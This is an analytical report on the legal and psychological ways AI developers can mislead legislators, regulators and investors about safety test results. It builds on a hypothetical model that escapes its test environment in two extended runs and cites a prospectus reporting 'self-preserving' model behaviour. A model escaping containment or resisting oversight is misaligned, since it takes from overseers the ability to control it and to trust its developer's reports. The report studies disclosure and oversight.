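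A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it refers to tests, it must have tests that support what it says. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The "no evidence" sentence has a similar flaw, because the developer's tests, taken together, contradict it.

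The FTC treats silence differently. *International Harvester* (1984) concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel over the driver when somebody loosened the fuel cap. The FTC decided that the manufacturer's failure to warn buyers properly was unfair but not deceptive. To decide whether a practice is unfair, the FTC has to weigh the injury to consumers against any benefits.

It's harder to say whether a blog post about AI safety counts as commercial speech. The closest precedent is probably *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which the California Supreme Court let a man sue Nike under the state's consumer laws over press releases and letters that defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike said it was taking part in a public debate, but the court treated the statements as commercial speech because the company was describing its own business to potential customers. Nike later settled, so no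 court decided whether the statements were false. A developer that describes its own model's test results seems to be in a very similar position, at least when the post accompanies a product launch. An essay about whether Congress should regulate AI is much less commercial.

The FTC's penalties for a first offence are weak. The Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) ended the agency's usual way of recovering customers' money through the federal courts. The agency often obtains only an order against repeating the deception, and can seek fines if the company disobeys. States can act faster. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, and the total can be large if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation.

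### Where the share offerings stand

Investors have stronger rights than customers, and Anthropic now has many investors. It filed an amended prospectus on 2 November 2026 and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day and opened well above that price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

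OpenAI is still private. It reportedly filed confidentially for an offering in June (Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Brockman has since said that the company will be ready in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), but OpenAI has not set a date.

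### Half-truths and silence in securities law

Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already applies to both companies, because it covers private sales of shares as well as public ones. It prohibits false statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. The rule can cover even a blog post if investors would rely on it. An investor who sues has to show that the company meant to deceive or was reckless, and that the deception caused a loss.

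The Supreme Court separated half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie*, a case that shows how much a company can leave out. Macquarie's subsidiary stored a fuel oil that typically contains nearly 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur cap that would apply from 2020 and threatened the market for this oil. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell 41%.

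Moab Partners, an investor, argued that SEC rules required Macquarie to disclose known trends like this one. The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors could sue over such an omission under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it made something the company had said misleading. The SEC can still enforce the disclosure duty. The justices declined to say when a half-truth is misleading, or whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions, according to Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split*.

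A developer that never mentions containment is therefore probably safe from an investor's lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b). Once it claims that its testing "found no evidence", it has to mention the two escapes if they are material. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, a missing fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. Two escapes in an unusual test might not matter much to investors in a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, but they would matter if they were likely to delay the company's next major model.

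Broad promises carry less legal risk than specific claims, because courts often treat general assurances as too vague for an investor to rely on. On the day Anthropic listed, for example, Amodei promised that the company would slow down whenever it needed more time to be sure of its models' safety, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A claim about test results carries more risk because it is specific enough to check.

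### The stricter duties of a prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the SEC. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable if the statement contains a material falsehood or half-truth, or omits a material fact that the rules require. The buyer doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and an honest mistake is no defence. SEC rules require the company to discuss its main risks, so saying nothing about a serious containment failure could also be unlawful.

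The developer couldn't easily avoid liability by rephrasing the sentence as an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it reached that opinion. "We believe the model stays in its test environment" implies that someone has checked the relevant tests.

A warning that something "may" happen can also mislead, if it already has. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed the private data of people who used its social network, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, according to International Business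 Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and one warns that "our AI models may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Anthropic is less exposed to this criticism, since its prospectus reportedly also discloses that some models have shown "self-preserving" behaviour.

*Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) limits shareholders' use of Section 11 by requiring them to show that their particular shares were registered under the statement they are challenging. Anthropic's offering contained about 980 million shares, but The Tech Portal reported that existing holders could sell about 3.6 billion others before the main restrictions on those shares expired, including some on the first day. Somebody who bought on the open market may be unable to tell whether their shares came from the offering.

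Section 11 also caps the purchase price used to calculate damages at the offering price. An investor who paid $111.50 when trading opened, and still held the shares when they were worth $90, would have lost $21.50 on each. She would recover nothing under section 11, because $90 is more than the $83 offering price.

### Statements to American regulators

When a developer speaks to a federal agency, the most important law is 18 U.S.C. 1001, which makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in any matter within the jurisdiction of the executive branch. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The law applies even if the speaker isn't under oath and the meeting is voluntary. An executive who lied about test results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could therefore be committing a crime.

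Half-truths are harder to prosecute. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man had borrowed $219,000 in three loans from a bank that later failed. When the government tried to collect, he disputed the balance and said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of his first loan. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a statement can be misleading without being false, and that the law he was charged under, section 1014, covered only false statements. Section 1014 concerns statements to banks and their regulators, but section 1001 also contains the word "false" and not "misleading".

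Section 1001 also covers "fraudulent" statements and the concealment of a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". But to prove concealment, prosecutors generally need to show that the speaker had a legal duty to disclose the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned an official's convictions for concealment because no clear rule had required him to disclose what he left out.

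An investor who reads a developer's blog post may therefore have better legal protection against half-truths than a federal official who meets the developer in person, though the official can ask follow-up questions.

### Answers to the European Commission

The EU's rule is much broader. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 101 lets it fine a developer that intentionally or negligently responds with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

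Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal, and 3% of that is almost $1 billion. A fine imposed in 2027 could be larger, because it would be based on revenue for all of 2026. California could fine the company at most $1 million for the same statement.

Whether an answer is incomplete depends on the question. If the Commission asks for every case in which the model left its test environment, under any settings, the "no evidence" sentence is both incorrect and incomplete. If it asks only for the results of the standard containment test, the developer could report the 200 runs and argue that it had answered in full. But the Commission has to state the purpose of its request, and a developer that knows officials are assessing containment would struggle to explain why it left out 50 relevant runs.

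The penalty for misleading answers covers only replies to a formal request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request, and a misleading remark there would not trigger the penalty. An official who hears something important in the dialogue should ask for it again in the formal request.

### Does a voluntary staff briefing count?

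Section 1001 also covers statements to Congress, but Congress narrowed that coverage in 1996, partly to keep ordinary lobbying and advocacy out of the criminal law. Subsection (c) limits it to administrative matters, such as claims for payment and legally required submissions, and to "any investigation or review, conducted pursuant to the authority of any committee", subcommittee, commission or office of Congress.

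If a developer asks to meet committee staff to preview a new model, and the committee has no inquiry open, the briefing probably doesn't qualify as part of an investigation or review. A federal appeals court enforced this limit in *United States v. Pickett* (2004). A Capitol Police officer had left white powder and a note at a security post as a joke, soon after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The court overturned his false-statement conviction because prosecutors had not connected the note to any investigation or review.

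Once there is an inquiry, people can be prosecuted for misleading it even in an informal setting. In 2005 staff of a House committee interviewed the baseball player Miguel Tejada in a hotel room while looking into whether another player had lied to the committee. Tejada wasn't under oath, but he later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for misleading the staff about steroids. President Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen pleaded guilty under section 1001 itself in 2018, for lying in a written statement to two congressional committees about a property project in Moscow.

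It is hard to say what counts as a "review". A committee that oversees cybersecurity could claim that everything it hears about AI and hacking contributes to a continuing review. A defendant could reply that this reading would make nearly every conversation with staff a potential crime, which Congress was trying to avoid in 1996. Few cases address how informal a review can be, and a court would probably hesitate to imprison someone on the committee's broad reading.

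Whether section 1001 applies may also depend on who asked for the meeting. It isn't publicly known who asked for the classified briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to House staff in April 2026. Section 1001 may well have applied if the committee called the companies in as part of its work on AI security, but probably didn't if the companies offered to come. The August case is clearer because Ogles and Ramirez wrote to OpenAI about a particular security incident. A reply to that letter looks much more like part of a review, particularly if the subcommittee had authorised one.

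Even when section 1001 applies, prosecutors have to prove what the speaker said. Staff briefings rarely produce a transcript, and attendees may remember the conversation differently. A committee could avoid doubt about whether the section applies by stating in writing beforehand that the briefing is part of a named review, and it could avoid disputes about what was said by keeping a record.

California's SB 53 might fill some of the gap, since its ban doesn't exclude statements to Congress, but it isn't a reliable way to keep federal briefings honest. To enforce it, the state's attorney general would have to find out about a private and perhaps classified conversation. The developer would also argue that the First Amendment protects people who petition the government, a defence that courts first developed in antitrust cases.

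### Testimony at a hearing

A witness under oath also risks prosecution for perjury, which requires a material statement that the witness does not believe to be true. But an evasive answer is not perjury if it is literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer in a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account for almost five years. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the answer was literally true, and said it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and press him.

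The same would happen with the containment claim. Suppose a member asks whether the model has ever left its test environment, and the witness replies that "our testing found no evidence" of it. The reply sounds like a denial, but a defence lawyer would say that it described only the standard test. The member needs to follow up by asking whether the model got out in any run, with any settings. A witness who knows about the two escapes and answers no is plainly lying under oath. Each member has only five minutes for questions, so many witnesses won't face the follow-up.

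The law against obstructing Congress, section 1505 of the criminal code, is better suited to half-truths. It punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs a congressional committee's inquiry or investigation. In 1996 Congress defined "corruptly" to mean acting with an improper purpose, including by making a "false or misleading statement" or withholding information. An executive who chose the "no evidence" wording to steer a committee away from the two escapes could commit obstruction without committing perjury. He doesn't have to be under oath, but the committee must have an inquiry under way, so section 1505 doesn't cover most voluntary briefings either.

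The House also requires witnesses from outside government to complete a "Truth in Testimony" form, which is mostly about conflicts of interest. Witnesses disclose whom they represent, relevant federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and positions in organisations with an interest in the subject. Members could learn from these disclosures that a developer sells its model to the Pentagon, but not how often the model escaped. The form includes a warning that giving a committee false information, or concealing material information from it, is a crime under section 1001.

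### What lobbying reports record

Companies that lobby the federal government file a quarterly report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. It lists the subjects and bills they lobbied on, their lobbyists' names, roughly how much they spent, and which chambers of Congress and agencies the lobbyists contacted. It doesn't name the officials they met or describe what anyone said, so a developer could give two offices contradictory accounts of whether its model ever escapes and still file an accurate report.

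Some briefings may not appear in a company's lobbying reports. The Act doesn't count testimony to a committee, or written answers to an official's request for specific information, as lobbying contacts. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if she spends at least 20% of her time working for the company on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who flies in for two days of meetings is unlikely to reach that threshold. If he goes without the company's lobbyists, its report need not mention the offices he visited.

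### The British and Australian parliaments

The UK and Australia treat misleading a committee as an offence against parliament, whether or not the witness is under oath. In Britain, a witness who deliberately misleads a select committee can be in contempt of the House of Commons. In 2016 the House formally admonished two former executives of the *News of the World*, Colin Myler and Tom Crone, for misleading a committee about phone hacking at the newspaper, and imposed no other punishment. The Commons has not fined anyone since the seventeenth century, but lying to a committee under oath is a crime that the courts can punish.

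The Australian Senate's rule best fits the example. A witness may not give evidence that she knows to be false or misleading in a material particular, or that she does not believe on reasonable grounds to be substantially true. A witness who never asked about the other 50 runs could break this rule without lying. The Senate can imprison an individual for up to six months or fine a company up to A$25,000, a small sum for a large developer. Like the American perjury law, the rule applies to witnesses before a committee, so it does not cover a private conversation with a senator's staff.

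### The same sentence in six settings

The table applies if an American court or the relevant authority reads "our testing" as meaning, or at least implying, all 250 runs. If the speaker honestly didn't know about the two escapes, the criminal laws don't apply, but the company could still be liable to investors who bought in the offering, and the FTC could still act.

| Setting | Main legal test | If the speaker knew of the escapes | If the speaker honestly did not know | Maximum penalty |
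|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | FTC Act: likely to mislead customers on something that matters to them | Probably unlawful if the post promotes a product; may also break SB 53 and Rule 10b-5 | Still deceptive if it promotes a product | Usually an FTC order for a first offence; $1 million under SB 53 |
| SB 53 transparency report | Materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Unlawful | Lawful only if the claim was reasonable | $1 million per violation |
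| Answer to a formal EU request | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Unlawful if the question covered the other runs | Unlawful if the developer was negligent | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Voluntary staff briefing | Section 1001, only within an "investigation or review" | Probably no federal crime; SB 53 might apply | No federal crime | Usually none; five years in prison if there is a review and the statement is false |
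| Sworn testimony to Congress | Perjury: a statement the witness does not believe | Perjury if the answer is plainly false; possibly obstruction if it is only misleading | No crime | Five years in prison for each offence |
| Prospectus | Section 11: a material falsehood, half-truth or required fact left out | Unlawful if the escapes are material | Still unlawful if the escapes are material | Investors' losses, measured from the offering price at most |

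## How do preparation and messaging change what the audience learns?

Preparation can leave an audience with a false belief even when nobody lies. Several people usually shorten, check and rephrase test findings before a committee hears them. Most of their changes have a good reason, but the qualifications tend to disappear. Experiments suggest that listeners often don't notice when a speaker answers a different question from the one asked, and that people who mislead with true statements consider themselves more honest than their listeners consider them.

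### From the test log to the committee room

Companies rarely publish how they prepare for briefings, so this section uses an invented example. A developer's model never escaped in 200 standard test runs but escaped twice in 50 extended ones. The company has agreed to brief a congressional committee, and its testing team has written a 30-page report on all 250 runs.

A manager first chooses which results to present. She has to leave most of them out, because the committee has an hour and some of the results may be wrong. Suppose the model escaped twice in the longer runs, but an engineer may have misconfigured the network, in which case the escapes would be weak evidence about the model. She writes a good summary: "No escapes in 200 standard runs. Two escapes in 50 extended runs, cause under investigation." A less careful manager might have left out the two escapes until the investigation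 ended. That would be a problem because people tend to investigate unwelcome results much more thoroughly than welcome ones, so the unwelcome ones are more often still under investigation at the time of the briefing.

The summary then goes to a lawyer, who checks that the company can support each claim. She also removes trade secrets and anything that could help an attacker. She worries that the company will guess at a cause and later have to correct itself in front of Congress. She may also worry about how the sentence would look in a lawsuit. She deletes the mention of the extended runs, which leaves "No escapes in 200 standard runs".

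The communications team turns the lawyer's version into a talking point, so that everyone who speaks for the company gives the same account in words a non-specialist can follow. Few people outside the company know what a "standard run" is, so the sentence becomes "our testing found no evidence that the model leaves its test environment". This is easier to understand, but it omits the number of runs and the word "standard", so a listener can no longer tell that there was any other kind of run.

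Next, the executive practises answering colleagues who play hostile committee members. This is the company's best chance to recover information lost earlier in the preparation. If someone asks "has it ever got out?" and the executive phones the testing team to check, she'll hear about the two escapes. If her colleagues instead help her find a comfortable reply, she'll still become more fluent, but she'll learn to describe the company's many layers of containment and move on without hearing about the escapes.

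The company also needs a demonstration that is safe, fits into ten minutes and is unlikely to crash, so it shows the model fixing a spreadsheet on a sealed computer. The committee sees one successful run of a task the company already expected the model to complete.

At the briefing, a legislator asks whether the model has ever escaped, and the executive gives the answer she practised. She may believe it, because she has seen only the talking points. Each person who worked on them started from the previous person's draft, and nobody checked the final wording against the logs.

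### What a lawyer may tell a witness

Lawyers have long argued about how far they may shape what a witness says. The American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (Formal Opinion 508, 2023) treats preparation as part of a lawyer's job, and lawyers who neglect it may be breaking professional rules. They may go through likely questions, review documents with the witness and suggest words that make the witness's meaning clear. They may also advise the witness to answer only the question asked and not to volunteer information.

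Preparation becomes unethical coaching if the lawyer advises or helps the witness to testify falsely, which the association's Model Rule 3.4(b) prohibits. She may explain that "I do not recall" is a proper answer when it is true, but she may not say "the less you recall the better", because that encourages the witness to lie about what he remembers. She also may not tell a witness to "downplay" how often they met to prepare. One New York lawyer lost his licence for giving that advice.

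Except in extreme cases, courts haven't settled whether a lawyer may script testimony that is true, according to the American Bar Association. A federal court in California considered it unacceptable for a lawyer, especially a prosecutor, to direct a witness to use or avoid particular words, though it found no evidence that the witness had testified falsely. A federal appeals court was more lenient toward two lawyers who had pushed a witness hard over the wording of an affidavit. It overturned their disbarment because there was no evidence that they had acted in bad faith or that the testimony was false.

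These rules would probably stop a lawyer from telling the executive to deny the two escapes, but they might not stop her from suggesting "our testing found no evidence" if she could argue that the phrase was accurate for the standard runs.

Advice to volunteer nothing, which is reasonable in a courtroom, can also do more harm in a congressional hearing. A trial witness who follows it still faces an opposing lawyer, who has usually obtained the relevant documents beforehand and can question him for hours. A member of Congress has five minutes to question an AI executive and may never have seen the test report.

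Model Rule 3.9 applies some of a lawyer's courtroom duties to appearances before legislatures and government agencies. It covers official hearings and meetings where a lawyer represents a client and either of them presents evidence or argument. The lawyer must disclose that she is there for a client. She must not knowingly make a false statement of fact, offer false evidence or help a witness testify falsely.

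But Rule 3.9 leaves out a courtroom duty that would be particularly useful here. When a lawyer appears before a judge without the other side present, Rule 3.3(d) requires her to disclose every material fact she knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, including facts that don't help her client. A closed briefing by a single company is one-sided in the same way. Rule 3.9 also binds only lawyers, and executives and policy staff usually do most of the talking. The association's rules are only models, and each state adopts its own version.

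### Do listeners notice a dodge?

The executive was asked about escapes and described her company's containment measures. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) tested whether people notice this kind of switch. They showed 333 people online a four-minute clip from a mock political debate. One speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, but some viewers saw him asked about health care and others about illegal drugs. Viewers then chose which of four options had been the question.

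Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% correctly identified the question when the speaker had answered it, but only 39% did when he had dodged it. Among viewers who had been thinking about whether they liked him, 25% identified the dodged question, the same as random guessing. That rose to 69% among viewers told to watch for whether he answered the question. Rogers and Norton's explanation is that people normally use their limited attention to judge the speaker, and assume that his answer is relevant.

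A dodge works best when it stays close to the subject. In a second experiment, with 243 people, 70% of those who heard the health-care answer after a question about the War on Terror remembered the question, compared with 54% of those who heard it after the question about drugs. The War on Terror group also rated the speaker lower, at 2.75 on a six-point scale compared with 3.28. An executive asked about escapes will probably look evasive if they talk about chip exports, but less so if they talk about containment.

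In the third experiment, with 275 people, viewers rated the speaker 3.24 when he answered the wrong question fluently, but only 2.78 when he answered the right question with pauses and "um"s. An engineer who hesitates while trying to remember which runs had which settings may therefore make a worse impression than an executive who fluently avoids the question, so even companies with nothing to hide have a reason to rehearse.

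One easy remedy may be to keep the text of the question on the screen during the answer. In Rogers and Norton's last experiment, with 288 people, this raised the share who could identify the dodged question from 39% to 88%. A committee could do the same, although Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption like "the economy" might help the dodger.

The effect varied a good deal between experiments. In the third, 67% of viewers remembered the dodged question. Participants were also watching a stranger being questioned. A member of Congress who wrote the question would presumably remember it better, though her colleagues and people watching at home might not.

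### Misleading people with true statements

If the executive knows about the escapes and describes the containment measures so that the committee will think no escapes happened, she is paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone selling a used car that has failed to start twice in the past year. When a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and that it started with no trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

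To test how well this works, Rogers and colleagues had 80 students negotiate face to face. Each student played the owner of land worth much more as a commercial site than as a housing development. The buyer, a trained assistant, secretly planned to use it commercially. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered with lines such as "We have only ever developed residential property before". Afterwards the students learned the real plan.

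| What the buyer did | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price the seller would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between paltering and lying were not statistically significant, so paltering appears to have deceived people about as well as lying did. The students also trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally before the researchers revealed what the buyers had done. The palterers' reputations suffered only because of that disclosure.

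People who palter judge it less harshly than the people they mislead. In another experiment, 258 people played either the seller or the buyer of a car with engine trouble. The sellers rated the ethics of their own misleading answer at 3.42 out of 7, while the buyers rated the same answer at 2.49. In 98 online negotiations over land, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it at 2.8. Among buyers told to be honest, 20% still paltered.

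An executive could therefore leave a briefing believing she had told the truth, and be surprised when a committee staffer who later sees the logs accuses her of deceiving Congress. Having a lawyer check each sentence for accuracy wouldn't prevent this. The car seller's answer would pass that check, because everything in it is true. The company also needs someone to consider what the listener will believe by the end of the briefing.

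Asking directly seems to help a little. In an experiment with 255 people, those who imagined paltering in reply to a question about a car's engine judged themselves more harshly, and felt more obliged to disclose information, than those who imagined volunteering the same misleading remark. Rogers and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people who bought a computer with a faulty hard drive never heard about the fault if they didn't ask direct questions.

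Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other studies, which she denies. Her collaborators record who gathered their data in a project called Many Co-Authors, and its *Living #49* gives some reassurance about this paper. Three of her four co-authors state there that she helped collect data only for a preliminary survey of 184 executives, and the fourth doesn't know. In that survey, 52% of the executives said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% admitted to outright lies. Because of her reported role in the survey, these two figures deserve less weight than the experiments.

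Another weakness of the experiments is that most participants were selling imaginary cars or land for small sums. A company that expects to brief the same committee for years has more to lose if the truth comes out, so it may be more careful.

### What company earnings calls show

Earnings calls give some evidence about how real executives behave. Managers read prepared remarks on the quarter's results and then take questions from financial analysts, a format similar to that of a congressional hearing.

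In *Can Investors Detect Managers' Lack of Spontaneity?* (2016), accounting researcher Joshua Lee tried to identify managers who stick to a script when they answer questions. He compared how they used small words, like pronouns and prepositions, in their answers and in their prepared remarks, reasoning that a manager who uses them the same way in both is probably still following a script. Investors tended to react badly to answers that resembled the prepared remarks. The measure is indirect, since some people speak formally without a script.

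According to a press release from the American Accounting Association, Lee suggests that investors listen for a shift from spontaneous answers to ones that sound scripted, which may mean the subject is sensitive. A committee member could listen for the same shift, such as when an executive talks easily about a model's coding skills and then becomes very formal about containment. Lee also acknowledges that a script may be "the lesser of two evils" for a manager who might otherwise let slip something damaging.

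Managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer a question, with replies like "we do not disclose those numbers", "I don't know" or "let's discuss it after the call". *Non‐Answers During Conference Calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2021) found that about 11% of analysts' questions got a non-answer of this kind, and that the rate was stable over time and similar across industries. An earlier draft (2019) describes using software to search for such phrases in just over two million pairs of questions and answers from 2002 to 2015.

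The 11% is a rough estimate. When Gow and colleagues tested the software on 500 answers that people had classified, it found 79% of the non-answers, but about 41% of the answers it flagged were false positives. The software also looks only for open refusals, so it would normally count the health-care answer in the mock debate as an answer. If executives also dodge questions, analysts go without the information they asked for more often than the software can detect.

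Gow and colleagues found that managers more often declined to answer questions that were complex, had a negative tone or asked for more detail. Managers also tended not to answer questions about the company's performance, although less so when the news was good. The same was true of questions about proprietary information, particularly when competition was intense. A good question about a dangerous failure in an AI test would have several of these features. In the 2019 draft, they also reported that managers were less willing to discuss future performance shortly before the company sold shares or debt, when a careless answer carries more legal risk. If AI executives behave similarly, they may be unusually guarded before a share offering.

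These findings are more likely to apply to AI executives as speakers than to legislators as listeners. An executive at a hearing has many of the same reasons to be guarded as one on an earnings call, including competitors and lawsuits. But legislators are very different from analysts, who typically specialise in one industry and question the same companies every three months. Analysts also find out fairly soon if they were misled, because the next results disappoint and the share price falls. *Does Silence Speak?* (Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen, 2010) even provides evidence that investors hold an unanswered question against the company.

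A legislator may question an AI company once or twice a year, between hearings on other subjects. If the company misled her about a model's escape from a test environment, she will not learn of it from a fall in the share price, and she may never find out. But many politicians are experts at avoiding questions and may recognise when a witness is doing it. Their staff can also study the transcript, and a committee can call a witness back.

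None of these studies tested legislators, so nobody knows how often they would notice an evasive answer. But evasion probably harms an executive less in front of a committee than in front of analysts.

### Wording that misleads about AI risk

Some wording problems are especially common with AI risk, because most claims about it summarise experiments that the audience never saw.

The phrase "no evidence of", for example, means little unless the listener knows how hard anyone looked. Scientists use it to avoid claiming that they have proved something impossible, but it would be true even if the developer had run no tests. Suppose a model escapes from its test environment once in every 1,000 runs on average. The chance of seeing no escapes in 200 runs would be about 82% (0.999²⁰⁰), yet if customers ran the model a million times under the same conditions, it would escape about 1,000 times. With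 3,000 test runs, the chance of seeing no escapes would fall to about 5%. The executive could say "we saw no escapes in 200 runs with our standard settings", which is no harder to understand and gives the committee two obvious follow-up questions.

Developers also report results against thresholds they defined themselves. An executive might say that a model is "below our threshold for high cyber risk". A threshold is useful because it can commit the company to a decision before it sees the result, and it saves listeners from interpreting a raw score. But a legislator may assume that "high risk" has its everyday meaning.

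Suppose the company's safety framework sets the threshold at 20 successes in 40 hacking exercises, and the model succeeds in 19. The executive's statement that the model is below the threshold is accurate, but it would also be accurate if the model had failed every exercise, or if the company had raised the threshold from 15 to 20 a month earlier. To interpret the claim, a listener needs to know the score, the threshold and when the company last changed the threshold.

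Averages can hide the worst case. Suppose a developer tests its safeguards with 1,000 dangerous requests in each of ten subjects. The safeguards block every request in nine of the subjects, but only 90% of those about biological weapons. The developer can truthfully report that they block 99% of dangerous requests, although 100 requests about biological weapons got through. The average is a reasonable way to compare this version of the safeguards with the last one, but a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because he won't choose his subject at random. Combining all of the developer's containment tests creates the same problem. Two escapes in 250 runs is a rate of 0.8%, but the rate in the runs with more time and tools was 4%.

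A demonstration can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. A company could alarm a committee by having its model break into a mock network with weak defences, or reassure the committee by showing the model refuse a crude request for bomb-making instructions. Both demonstrations would be genuine, but the committee would learn little about whether the model could break into a well-defended network or would refuse a more skilfully worded request.

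Companies have good reasons to choose their demonstrations carefully. A live example can teach a non-specialist something that a table of scores can't, and a software crash wastes everyone's time. But if a team tries twenty tasks and shows the one that works best, the audience can't see that selection. The public accounts of Anthropic's demonstration to House members, for example, didn't mention how the company had chosen the bank task.

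A committee can learn more by choosing the target itself from a list of safe ones and asking the company to run the demonstration several times. It also learns something useful if the company objects that the model works only on one particular target.

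## Why does silence not give the bad news away?

In theory, a developer that keeps quiet about a bad test result gives itself away, because sensible listeners will assume the worst. This often fails because listeners don't know whether the developer ran the test. Disclosure can also have drawbacks for the developer, and experiments suggest that many people aren't suspicious enough of silence. If developers had to say which tests they had run, their silence about the results would be more revealing, though some might respond by running fewer tests.

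### Why everyone should speak

Suppose every developer has a safety score for its new model, from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe), and all scores in that range are equally likely. A developer may publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false one. Customers trust each model according to its score. If they see no score, they assume the model is as safe as the average model without a published score.

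If nobody published, customers would treat every model as a 0.5, and any developer with a higher score would benefit from publishing it. Once they publish, the silent developers have scores between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. A developer with a score of 0.4 now has a reason to publish too. The average score of the silent developers falls to 0.125, then to about 0.06, and eventually only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

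Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can report the data precisely, describe them vaguely or leave them out, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom suggested that such models could also describe a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. If the argument held for AI, governments would need only to ban lies, not to require disclosure.

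The argument rests on four assumptions, which are all doubtful for briefings on AI:

- **The listener knows that the company has the information.** A committee knows that developers test their models, but often not whether a developer ran a particular test.
- **Somebody can verify what the company says.** If a developer could invent a good score without much risk, publishing one would prove little.
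- **Disclosure is free.** A detailed test report takes work to prepare and can help competitors or attackers.
- **The listener assumes the worst of silence.** This requires her to notice the silence, which is harder when an executive dodges the question or palters.

### When the company may have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Managers can't justify withholding it by saying that competitors would benefit. He argued that they can stay silent because investors aren't sure they have any information. A company that never ran a test can't easily prove that it has no result, so a company with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test.

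To see how much this matters, suppose that each developer has tested its model with probability 0.75 and that outsiders can't tell which developers have. Safety is still uniform between 0 and 1. A developer with a result publishes it if the score is better than what customers would assume from silence. Call that level T. We can find it in five steps:

1. A quarter of all developers are silent because they have no result. Their models have an average safety of 0.5.
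2. The other three quarters have a result, and a fraction T of them scored below T. So 0.75T of all developers are hiding a poor result, and their scores average T/2.
3. Customers can't tell these developers apart, so they average over everyone who is silent. The average is (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75T × T/2) ÷ (0.25 + 0.75T).
4. A developer that scores exactly T does equally well by publishing and by keeping quiet, so the average in step 3 must equal T.
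5. Multiplying out gives 0.125 + 0.375T² = 0.25T + 0.75T², which simplifies to 3T² + 2T − 1 = 0, or (3T − 1)(T + 1) = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is T = 1/3.

Developers that score below one third therefore keep quiet. They make up 0.75 × 1/3, or 25%, of all developers. Another 25% have no result, so half of all developers are silent, and half of the silent ones are hiding a low score.

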